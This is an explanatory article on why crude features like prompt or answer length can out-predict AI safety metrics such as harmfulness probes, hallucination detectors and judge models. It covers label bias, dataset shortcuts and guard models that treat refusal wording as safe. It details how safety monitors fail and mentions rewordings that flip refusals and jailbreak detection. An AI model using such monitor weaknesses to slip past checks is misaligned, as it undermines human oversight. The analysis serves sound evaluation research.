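# When surface features predict AI failures better than safety metrics do

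## What it means for a surface feature to beat a safety metric

AI developers use automatic scores to predict when a system will fail, such as by stating something false, deceiving its user or complying with a dangerous request. Sometimes a cruder measurement, such as the number of words in the prompt or the answer, predicts these failures at least as well as the score designed for the job. Researchers disagree about what this means. Medicine has a large, well-documented case of the same kind, and its causes are easier to see.

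Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how well 272 types of laboratory test predicted whether 669,452 patients of two large Boston hospitals would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, having an order on record was associated with a different chance of survival, regardless of the test result and after adjusting for age, sex and race. The chance was usually lower, but it was higher for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

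They then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type. For 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of those tests.

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived less often (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). The hour predicts survival because doctors mostly see sick people in the middle of the night, so a 4 am order reflects a doctor's worry, which the record may not hold anywhere else. Sick patients also get more tests. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that patients in a severe pre-operative health class had about five times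 as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest class.

The explanation is probably incomplete. When Agniel and colleagues accounted for whether the patient was in hospital or visiting a clinic, part of the link between the hour of a test and survival remained, and some blood measurements rise and fall over the day for biological reasons. Still, the link is no reason for hospitals to stop testing at 4 am, and it doesn't make white cell counts worthless.

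### The terms

A surface feature is a property of a prompt or answer that nobody designed to measure safety, such as its length, language, formatting or wording. The hour at which a hospital draws blood is a similar feature of a blood test. A safety metric is a score that somebody built to detect or predict a failure. Examples include harmfulness scores, hallucination detectors (which look for invented facts) and many probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Anthropic's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes such probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time.

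To check either kind of predictor, researchers need failure labels, which mark the answers that were failures. The labels come from people, from a formula that compares the answer with a reference text, or from a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's answer was a failure. The outcome in the Boston study, death, was unusually clear-cut, but even there the hospitals identified deaths mainly by matching patients to a government file, with some errors. Failure labels for AI answers are usually more open to dispute.

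The usual yardstick is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, with half credit for ties:

AUROC = P(failure scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank failures below non-failures. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows that when a predictor's output is only yes or no, the formula reduces to the average of its sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and its specificity (the share of non-failures it doesn't flag).

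A surface feature beats a safety metric when its AUROC is higher on the same answers with the same failure labels. The comparison means little otherwise, and *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires this condition in its audit of probes. In the part of the audit that varied the persona in the conversation, the probe outscored response length in only one of four model families. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, found a near-tie, with an AUROC of 0.686 for the length of a model's reasoning and 0.688 for a trained uncertainty score.

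A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. In the hospital example, the confounder is illness, which leads to both the 4 am blood test and the death. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) diagram this relationship in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms in hospital data.

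An older definition of a confounder included any variable that precedes the supposed cause and is associated with both it and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that this is too loose because adjusting for such a variable sometimes creates bias where there was none. They propose defining a confounder as a member of a minimal sufficient set of prior variables, which is a set that removes the bias when an analyst adjusts for all of it but not when any member is left out. The simplest example is a variable that causes both the supposed cause and the outcome.

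### Predicting a failure, causing it, and discrediting the metric

When response length has a higher AUROC than a probe, the result directly supports the claim that length predicts failure, but only for data like the test data. A reader may also conclude that length causes failure or that the probe is bad, but the AUROC does not directly support either claim.

The causal claim is about what would happen if somebody changed the feature. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) give the standard warning in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*. An algorithm may find that a previous stay in hospital predicts death from heart failure, but that doesn't mean refusing to admit patients would save them. Prediction needs inputs, outputs and a measure of accuracy, while a causal conclusion also needs knowledge of how the data came about, unless an experimenter assigns the supposed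 cause at random.

The best predictor is not necessarily the most likely cause, so predictive rank is a poor guide to causal structure even when there is no confounder. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) gives a reason. A model fitted to a limited sample makes errors partly because its form is wrong and partly because the sample is noisy. A simpler, wrong model can be so much less affected by the noise that it predicts new cases better than the correct model does.

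A safety metric can still measure something real when a surface feature predicts failures better. Agniel and colleagues could model two consecutive tests for 210 test types, and for 127 of these, including the white cell count, the best prediction used timing and result together. The count gave doctors information that the hour of the test did not, although the hour alone predicted survival better than the count alone.

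### Features of the prompt and features of the answer

Prompt length differs from answer length because the prompt exists before the model does anything. A prompt's features can therefore cause the model's behaviour but cannot result from it. This also makes them useful early. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), for example, uses relationships among prompts to choose which apparently safe ones to test further.

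An experimenter can also rewrite a prompt and run it again. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested each harmful request in five forms with the same meaning. For roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the requests, the model refused some forms and complied with others. However, a prompt feature doesn't necessarily cause a failure just because it comes before it. A hard task may need a long description and also be easy to get wrong, in which case prompt length would predict failure without causing it.

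An answer's surface features arise along with the model's behaviour and may be symptoms of it. A model that invents findings will often write more than one that doesn't. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, answers with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones. Deleting half of a hallucinated answer would not make the rest true. Instructing the model to be brief might help, but changing the prompt can alter much more about the answer than its length.

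The difference matters for statistical adjustment too. Hernán and colleagues describe how adjusting for birthweight can mislead research on smoking in pregnancy. Smoking itself lowers birthweight, although adjustment seems appropriate because birthweight is associated with both maternal smoking and infant death. Among low-weight babies, those of smokers die less often, which makes smoking appear beneficial. Answer length can create the same problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a persona in the prompt causes unsafe answers, and the persona also makes answers longer. Comparing only answers of equal length could then hide part of the persona's effect or even reverse its apparent direction.

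### A worked example with 2,000 tasks

A surface feature that has no effect on failure can still beat a safety metric, as a constructed case shows. A model fails 400 of 1,000 hard tasks and 50 of 1,000 easy ones. Prompts are long in 90% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones, but among tasks of equal difficulty, the model fails equally often on long and short prompts. A safety metric flags 50% of failures and 20% of non-failures, regardless of difficulty or prompt length. All the failure labels are correct.

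| Tasks | Number | Long prompt | Flagged by the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, failed | 400 | 360 | 200 |
| Hard, not failed | 600 | 540 | 120 |
| Easy, failed | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Easy, not failed | 950 | 95 | 190 |
| All failures | 450 | 365 | 225 |
| All non-failures | 1,550 | 635 | 310 |

Flagging every long prompt as a likely failure catches 365 of the 450 failures (81%). It also wrongly flags 635 of the 1,550 non-failures (41%), leaving the other 59% unflagged. The average of 81% and 59% gives an AUROC of 0.70. The safety metric catches 50% of failures and does not flag 80% of non-failures, which gives an AUROC of 0.65, so prompt length predicts failure better than the metric does.

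Among the hard tasks alone, length flags 360 of 400 failures and 540 of 600 non-failures. Both rates are 90%, so its AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. Its AUROC is also 0.50 among the easy tasks, where it flags 10% of failures and 10% of non-failures. The safety metric stays at 0.65 in both groups. Length did better than guessing over the whole collection only because that AUROC also counts pairs of one hard task and one easy task, which length can separate.

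The causal question has an equally definite answer. Long prompts fail 36.5% of the time and short ones 8.5%, a gap of 28 percentage points. To adjust for difficulty, take the gap between long and short prompts within each level and average over the levels:

½ × (40% − 40%) + ½ × (5% − 5%) = 0

If somebody shortened every prompt without changing the tasks, the model would still fail 450 times.

Length and the metric are both still useful, and which one predicts better depends on the mix of tasks in the batch. On a fresh batch with the same mix of hard and easy tasks, length would again be the better single predictor, and the two together would do better than either alone. Ranking tasks first by length and then by the metric's flag raises the AUROC to about 0.77, much as timing and result together did best for most of the Boston tests. On a batch of only hard tasks, the metric would beat length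 by 0.15.

The half credit for ties matters little here because both predictors are yes-or-no. Without it, length would score 0.48 and the metric 0.40, so their order would not change. Real comparisons often set a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the prompt is in English, against a finely graded score. Muschelli warns that in those comparisons, a small change in how ties are treated can change which predictor comes out ahead.

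### Five explanations

The example is easy to resolve because we know that difficulty causes both the long prompts and the failures. With real systems, the causes are disputed. Research on AI evaluation offers five explanations for why a surface feature predicts failure better than a safety metric, and several can be true at once.

1. The grading may favour the feature, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, because the failure labels contain errors that depend on it: surface feature → failure label ← actual failure.

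2. The way researchers assembled the test may give the answer away, a possibility that *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) raises about its own probe, whose harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets: dataset → surface feature, and dataset → label.

3. The metric may measure something other than the failure, as when a probe recognises a harmful request that the model then safely refuses, a distinction at the centre of the audit by Li and colleagues: harmful request → metric's score, while the model's response to the request → failure or no failure.

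4. The feature may change what the model does, which is how the rewording results in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* are most naturally read: surface feature → model's behaviour → failure.

5. The feature may be worth using whatever explains its success, as *HalluCXR* proposes for answer length as a cheap warning sign: surface feature → warning → human check, with the arrows between feature and failure left blank.

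## First view: the failure labels share the surface feature's bias

Suppose a grader often marks correct long answers as failures. Answer length will then seem to predict failure well, partly because it predicts the grader's mistakes.

Santilli and colleagues call it mutual bias when a predictor and the failure labels share an error, which distorts the predictor's measured performance. They studied uncertainty scores, which are safety metrics that estimate how unsure a model is of its answer. Developers use these scores to find false answers, assuming that a model is less sure when it is wrong.

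### How label errors change the AUROC

Let g be an answer's uncertainty score, and let h be the truth about the answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a randomly chosen correct answer i and wrong answer j, the true AUROC is:

true AUROC = P(gᵢ < gⱼ | hᵢ = 1, hⱼ = 0)

Researchers rarely know h. They have only a label, ĥ, so they calculate this instead:

measured AUROC = P(gᵢ < gⱼ | ĥᵢ = 1, ĥⱼ = 0)

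Santilli and colleagues work out the difference by sorting pairs of answers according to the truth. Let A be the true AUROC, p the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and q the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Assume for now that label errors are independent of the score, so that mislabelled correct answers have the same spread of scores as other correct answers, and likewise for wrong ones. Assume also that no two scores tie. Every pair then falls into one of four groups:

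| The answer labelled correct is really | The answer labelled wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the score agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | p × q | A |
| correct | correct | p × (1 − q) | ½ |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − p) × q | ½ |
| wrong | correct | (1 − p) × (1 − q) | 1 − A |

If both answers are correct, or both are wrong, the score can only match the labels by luck, which happens half the time. If both labels are wrong, the score agrees with them only when it ranks the pair backwards. Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and simplifying gives:

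measured AUROC = ½ + (p + q − 1) × (A − ½)

If p and q are both 90%, a metric with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better metric still scores higher. This order holds as long as p + q is more than 1, meaning the labels are better than random. In a small sample, chance can still reverse a small difference. Santilli and colleagues' derivation shows that only the order of the metrics is preserved, although they call the measured AUROC "unbiased" in this case.

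*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a special case in which the grader flips every label with the same probability. 0.80 again becomes 0.74 if that probability is 10%.

The result changes when label errors depend on the score. Suppose the grader's mistakes tend to agree with the score, so that it passes wrong answers the metric rates as likely correct and fails right answers the metric rates as likely wrong. The score then agrees with the labels more often than the last column of the table allows, and the measured AUROC is too high. If the mistakes tend to disagree with the score, the measured AUROC is too low. The size of the error differs between metrics, so a worse predictor can rank above a better one, and collecting more answers doesn't fix this.

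A metric is usually computed without the labels, and the grader assigns labels without using the metric. Santilli and colleagues therefore reason that any correlation between the metric and the labels must come from something in the prompt or answer that influences both. Length is their main example. Another is unusual vocabulary, which could make a model less certain and make its answer share fewer words with the reference answer.

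### How length affects both scores and labels

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each token a probability based on the text before it. One of the simplest uncertainty scores uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of these probabilities:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token L | all earlier tokens)

No factor is larger than 1, so adding a token can never make the answer more probable. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12. The model was equally sure at every step, but the longer answer looks much more uncertain. Perplexity, another common score, averages over tokens, so it is the same for both answers.

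Some more elaborate scores use the same product. Semantic entropy, for example, samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the probability is across the groups. Its standard version uses whole-answer probabilities, so length may influence it too.

Length affects many labels through the formula that compares an answer with a reference. ROUGE-L, which computer scientists designed for grading summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Dividing the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer gives precision, and dividing by the number of words in the reference gives recall. The usual version, F1, combines them:

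F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It replied with a 12-word sentence that named the author and gave the year of publication, 1813. The reference answer was just "1813", so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and F1 is 0.15. The paper counts any answer with an F1 below 0.3 as a hallucination, so this correct answer is labelled a hallucination.

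The same arithmetic applies to any one-word reference. An answer of n words that contains the reference once has an F1 of 2 ÷ (n + 1), so no answer longer than five words can reach 0.3. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers in common question-answering datasets have only one or two words. Santilli and colleagues, following an earlier study, told their models to answer with a brief but complete sentence, which almost guarantees a mismatch.

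### A worked example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 500 long answers and 500 short ones, and half of each group is correct. The grader labels every wrong answer wrong, but it also labels 60% of the long correct answers wrong.

| Answers | Number | Labelled wrong | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, wrong | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Long, correct | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Short, wrong | 250 | 250 | 0 |
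| Short, correct | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 650 | 350 |

With the true labels, length predicts failure no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), because half of the wrong answers and half of the correct ones are long. With the grader's labels, 400 of the 650 supposed failures are long (62%), and 250 of the 350 supposed successes are short (71%). Length's AUROC is then the average of these two percentages, about 0.66.

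In the same example, a real detector that flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones, regardless of length, has a true AUROC of 0.70. Under the grader's labels, it flags 395 of the 650 supposed failures (61%) and leaves 245 of the 350 supposed successes unflagged (70%), so its AUROC falls to about 0.65. Length scores slightly higher than that under the same labels, even though it carries no information about whether an answer is correct.

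This happens because of which correct answers the grader mislabels, not how many. If its 150 mistakes were spread evenly over long and short correct answers, the detector would still score 0.65, but length would return to 0.50.

### What happened when only the labels changed

Santilli and colleagues checked whether real comparisons have this problem by changing the labels while keeping the answers and uncertainty scores fixed. They tested eight uncertainty methods on answers from four small models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) to questions from four datasets.

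They graded the answers in seven ways. Some count the words an answer shares with the reference, and others compare numerical representations of the two texts. The remaining two are judge models. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether two texts agree, and Qwen2.5-72B is a much larger general model that they prompted to compare each answer with the reference.

Answer length competed well with the purpose-built methods when the labels came from word overlap or numerical representations, but it ranked last when they came from judge models. The answers and scores were the same, so only the labels can have caused the change.

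Four people then checked each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The judge models' labels matched theirs best. Most other graders' labels matched poorly, partly because their similarity scores need a cut-off to become yes-or-no labels, and a bad cut-off can give almost every answer the same label. On the answers where all four people agreed, ROUGE-L F1 clearly favoured short answers, while AlignScore separated correct from incorrect answers regardless of length.

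One could instead grade with ROUGE-L recall, which ignores the answer's length, but a model can exploit it by listing several answers, including the right one. Recall's grades also matched people's less well than the judge models' grades did.

Ielanskyi and colleagues studied the problem by deliberately choosing labels to make a method look good. When they averaged over several judge models, answer length ranked among the best three of 14 methods in 31% of their question-answering tests. When they picked the grader that most favored length, this rose to 56%. Purpose-built scores also gained, and perplexity rose from 12.5% to 44%. Choosing the grader can therefore raise a safety metric's ranking as much as a surface feature's.

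But 31% is a lot for a feature that ranked last under judge labels in Santilli and colleagues' comparison.

### Length under a judge model's labels

Janiak and colleagues found that length can remain competitive under judge labels. They used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three datasets: NQ-Open (real Google queries), TriviaQA and SQuAD. These are the average AUROCs when the prompt included five example questions with answers:

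| Predictor | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Eigenscore and eRank measure how widely the model's internal activations spread out. On Mistral, mean length beat four of the five purpose-built detectors and trailed semantic entropy by only 0.019. On Llama, it beat only eRank. The claim that length rivals complex detectors fits Mistral better than Llama. Janiak and colleagues also call the standard deviation of lengths particularly effective. That is reasonable for Llama, but on Mistral the standard deviation came last.

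A gap of 0.019 is also small compared with the noise in the labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that using a single judge can give an AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Averaging over three datasets may reduce this noise, but Janiak and colleagues used one judge and generally one run.

Their results support the argument about biased labels too. Without example answers in the prompt, the length of a single Mistral answer had an average AUROC of 0.908 under ROUGE labels, higher than any purpose-built detector. Under the judge's labels, it fell to 0.644, losing about two-thirds of its apparent advantage over guessing.

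ROUGE was much harsher than the judge. On NQ-Open, it passed only 7.8% of Mistral's answers, while the judge passed 39.0%. In Janiak and colleagues' human check, ROUGE caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. Like the grader in the worked example, it mostly erred by failing correct answers. Janiak and colleagues describe the result the other way round, calling ROUGE precise but prone to missing hallucinations. They chose the 200 answers in the check to highlight conflicts between ROUGE and the judge, so ROUGE is probably more reliable on ordinary answers.

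The most prominent number in *The Illusion of Progress*, a performance drop of up to 45.9%, is easy to misread. It refers to perplexity's AUROC on one dataset, which fell from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the judge. That is a 31% drop from the original value, but the paper's figure comes from dividing the difference by the lower value.

### Do the detectors just measure length?

Janiak and colleagues suspect that some detectors mainly pick up length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy's correlations were weaker, at 0.44 and 0.63. Perplexity's correlation was 0.84 on Llama but −0.42 on Mistral, so a label bias against long answers could help perplexity on one model and hurt it on the other.

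If wrong answers are longer, any good detector will correlate with length, so the correlation alone doesn't show that a detector merely measures length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests whether correctness explains the correlation for a confidence score based on an answer's first token. On the PopQA dataset, the score's correlation with length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models. Adjusting for whether the answers were correct shrank it to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, however, most of the correlation remained for two of the three models.

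Directly changing the length of answers gives clearer evidence. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.935 with one and 0.964 with four. It rose less on the other two datasets.

The statements stayed the same, so the detector can't have become better at finding false ones. The apparent improvement likely arises because repetition lowers ROUGE scores, which makes the labels depend even more on length. Janiak and colleagues do not name the detector they used, which makes the result harder to interpret. The experiment also concerns ROUGE labels, so it can't explain why length still predicts failure under a judge's labels.

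### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies share a version of Mistral-7B and three datasets, so it is surprising that length came last in one and near the top in the other. Several differences between the studies could contribute.

Santilli and colleagues measured the length of a single answer, while Janiak and colleagues got their best results for Mistral by averaging the lengths of ten. On Llama, with examples in the prompt, the length of one answer scored 0.671, below all five purpose-built detectors in the table, which matches Santilli and colleagues' finding. Averaging raised the score to 0.721, perhaps because the average captures how the model tends to respond to a question. Average length also requires ten times as many answers, so it is a less crude feature than it sounds.

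The prompts may matter as much. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", and most of their five examples were single words. A model that writes a paragraph after such a prompt has broken the pattern, perhaps because it doesn't know the answer. When every answer is a complete sentence, as in Santilli and colleagues' study, length depends more on phrasing.

Janiak and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. Adding the examples raised mean length's AUROC under judge labels from 0.645 to 0.713 on Mistral and from 0.680 to 0.721 on Llama. Semantic entropy's AUROC rose by only 0.020 on Mistral and 0.013 on Llama.

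Refusals may be another source of the shared bias. Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, although a model that says it doesn't know has not invented anything. A polite refusal is also much longer than a one-word answer. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 692 questions on NQ-Open and 924 on SQuAD, about 27% of the responses labeled as hallucinations on each dataset.

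But refusals can't explain the result for Mistral, which refused far less. Mean length did best on Mistral's TriviaQA answers, with an AUROC of 0.750, and Mistral refused only 11 of those 3,842 questions. The studies also probably scored refusals in much the same way, because Santilli and colleagues' judge checked whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and a refusal would normally fail that test.

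The two studies also differ in the other models, the judges and the competing metrics they used. Santilli and colleagues included probes trained on labelled answers, while Janiak and colleagues tested only detectors that need no such training. A feature with an AUROC of 0.65 can rank last among strong metrics and third among weak ones, so the rankings may disagree more than the underlying results do. Nobody has yet rerun both designs, changing one factor at a time.

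### Length under human labels

Biased automatic labels don't seem to be the whole explanation, because length can also predict failures better than uncertainty estimators when people do the grading. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares length with 46 uncertainty estimators on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every passage of an answer that the supplied documents contradicted or did not support. For Llama-2-13B, the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, while the best estimator reached 0.69.

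Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of Llama-2-13B's answers and 85% of the longest fifth. A difference this large could make length a useful warning sign, whatever its cause.

Length may predict failures partly because of how Agnimo and colleagues defined a failure. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained even one unsupported passage, so a longer answer had more chances to fail. If every sentence independently had a 10% chance of being unsupported, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers would fail. The labels would all be correct, and length would predict them very well, even though sentences in long answers would be no more likely to be unsupported than sentences in short ones.

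This differs from mutual bias because the grader makes no mistakes, so better graders would not help, but counting failures per sentence might. Wrong answers could also really be longer because models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent and then add further errors. Janiak and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it.

The result also depends on the model. For Mistral-7B on the same dataset, the leading predictors included the probability of the whole answer but not length. Biased labels can therefore give length an advantage, as the ROUGE results show, but length can also have one without them.

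### Are judge models free of bias?

Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models because they make fewer errors and show little sign of length bias, but say researchers should check each judge against human judgments before using it on a new task. If the same model serves as the judge and as part of the safety metric, the two may make the same mistakes. A judge that responds to writing style could also favour metrics that depend on how confident an answer sounds.

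Some length bias may remain too. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares a judge model with a detector that reads another model's internal activations. The judge's errors correlated with the length of the text it was assessing at 0.173, which corresponds to only about 3% of the variation in the errors. None of the features the researchers examined correlated with the detector's errors above 0.091. The judge's length bias is far smaller than ROUGE's, but it could matter when two predictors are nearly tied.

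Judges' verdicts also depend on their instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to grade the same responses from six models to 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version.

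Most of this came from wording differences that seem minor. The judge called 20.3% of DeepSeek's responses harmful when instructed to "assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% when instructed to "determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". Among prompt versions with the same structure and style, the rate differed by up to 20.1 percentage points.

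The average difference across the six models was 13.4 points, but only 2.1 for GPT-4.1. The models' safety rankings were fairly stable, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89 between versions. Agnimo and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced their judge on a set of long answers. The new judge found fewer hallucinations, but the comparison between uncertainty estimators hardly changed, so a failure rate can change without the ranking changing much.

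The instability is more worrying when it affects one type of prompt more than others. In Zhang's test, rewording the instructions moved the harm rate by 39.6 points for requests involving copyrighted material, by at most 5.4 points for any other category, and not at all for harassment. A crude feature that picks out copyright requests would therefore predict failure much better under some instructions than under others, even though the models' responses were the same.

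Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which instructions are most accurate. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest averaging results over several judges and prompts, and found that using four judges roughly halves the noise. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, so they also recommend tasks that need no judge, such as programming problems where a computer tests the code by running it.

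## Second view: the test data gives the answer away

A test can be unfair even when its failure labels are correct. If a researcher takes the harmful examples from one source and the harmless examples from another, the two groups usually differ in wording, length or format as well as in harm. A classifier can then separate them without detecting harm.

A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in one dataset but isn't what the classifier should detect. On this view, surface features do well because shortcuts are enough to pass the test, and sophisticated metrics may do well for the same reason.

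Tests of harmfulness probes often take their harmful prompts from a specialised collection such as HarmBench and their harmless ones from a general collection such as Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions like "Give three tips for staying healthy". Someone could learn to tell the two collections apart by a few typical words, without considering whether a request was dangerous.

### How a word-count classifier works

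A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and uses only how often each word appears. An n-gram classifier also counts short sequences, such as pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams) or groups of three (trigrams). Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used an old and simple version, Naive Bayes, which works in four steps:

1. List the words and sequences in the training prompts. Wang and colleagues kept those that appeared in at least two prompts.
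2. For each word, calculate its share of all the words in the harmful prompts and its share of all the words in the harmless ones. Programs usually add 1 to every count first, so that no share is zero.
3. Divide the harmful share by the harmless share. A ratio above 1 counts as evidence of harm.
4. For a new prompt, multiply the ratios of all its words, then multiply by the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in the training data. Flag the prompt if the result is above 1.

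odds of harm = (harmful prompts ÷ harmless prompts) × ratio(word 1) × … × ratio(word n)

The method is "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence.

Suppose the training data has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. "Write" is three times as common in the harmful ones, "tutorial" is ten times as common, "bread" is one-fifth as common, and all other words are equally common in both. For the request "write a tutorial on baking bread", the odds of harm are 3 × 10 × ⅕ = 6, so the classifier flags it. The calculation depends only on how often each word appears in this dataset's harmful and harmless prompts.

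More recent studies often use TF-IDF, which gives extra weight to words that few prompts contain. They feed the weighted counts into logistic regression, which learns one weight per word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that a linear probe is the same kind of classifier with activations in place of word counts. Any difference in performance between the two should therefore come from the inputs.

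### Word counts against harmfulness probes

Wang and colleagues trained probes on activations from seven models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each experiment paired one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset and kept 20% of the prompts for testing. The probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which used no language model, was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

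In a further test on three of the models, probes were 94% to 98% accurate even with activations from the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt. Separating these datasets evidently takes little understanding.

The probes did much worse on new datasets. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, then tested them on three datasets not used in training. The probes correctly passed 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, but caught at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. In the worst cases, they caught almost none.

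These numbers are weaker evidence against the probes than they seem. Each new collection contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy depended heavily on the cut-off above which a probe flags a prompt. A probe could score every HarmBench prompt above every Dolly prompt and still classify them all as harmless if every score fell below the cut-off.

Tsatsos found that a probe's cut-off can fail on a new dataset even when the probe still partly ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Cut-offs that caught 90% of harmful prompts in the training dataset caught only 19% to 34% of those in a different dataset, OR-Bench. Yet the same probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues' probes were unusable at their original cut-offs, but they may still have carried some information about harm.

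### What happens when the harm is removed

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became a request for instructions to make bread. The probes should have classified these cleaned prompts as harmless, but they did so for only 8% to 37% of them.

When GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the phrasing had caused many of the false alarms. Alarming words caused others. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contain such words, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

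This is good evidence that these probes used shortcuts, but it doesn't show that all probes must. The training data had few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so nothing in it would have trained a probe to ignore the phrasing, though better training data might.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm but that the probes fail to use this understanding. When they asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. However, they ran this test on the original datasets, which word counts also separate well, so it can't show that the models rely on anything deeper.

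### What the word counts pick up

A word-count classifier has one weight per word, so researchers can see what it learned. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) does this for word lists that separate refusals from compliant answers. The refusal list included "cannot" and "harmful", but also "sleep", "cooking" and "solar". The last three have nothing to do with refusing and presumably reflect the dataset's topics. The lists had an AUROC of about 0.93 on the kind of data they came from and about 0.65 on other kinds of data.

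*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem in a TF-IDF detector for successful jailbreaks, where a prompt gets around a model's safety training. The detector gave high scores to text that resembled step-by-step instructions, but many successful jailbreaks weren't written that way. The researchers conclude that the detector works "more as a stylistic classifier than a true safety detector".

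### Guard models that treat refusal phrases as safe

Large safety classifiers can learn shortcuts too. Many developers use guard models, which are language models trained to check prompts and answers for harm. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets used to train these models. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label "harmful".

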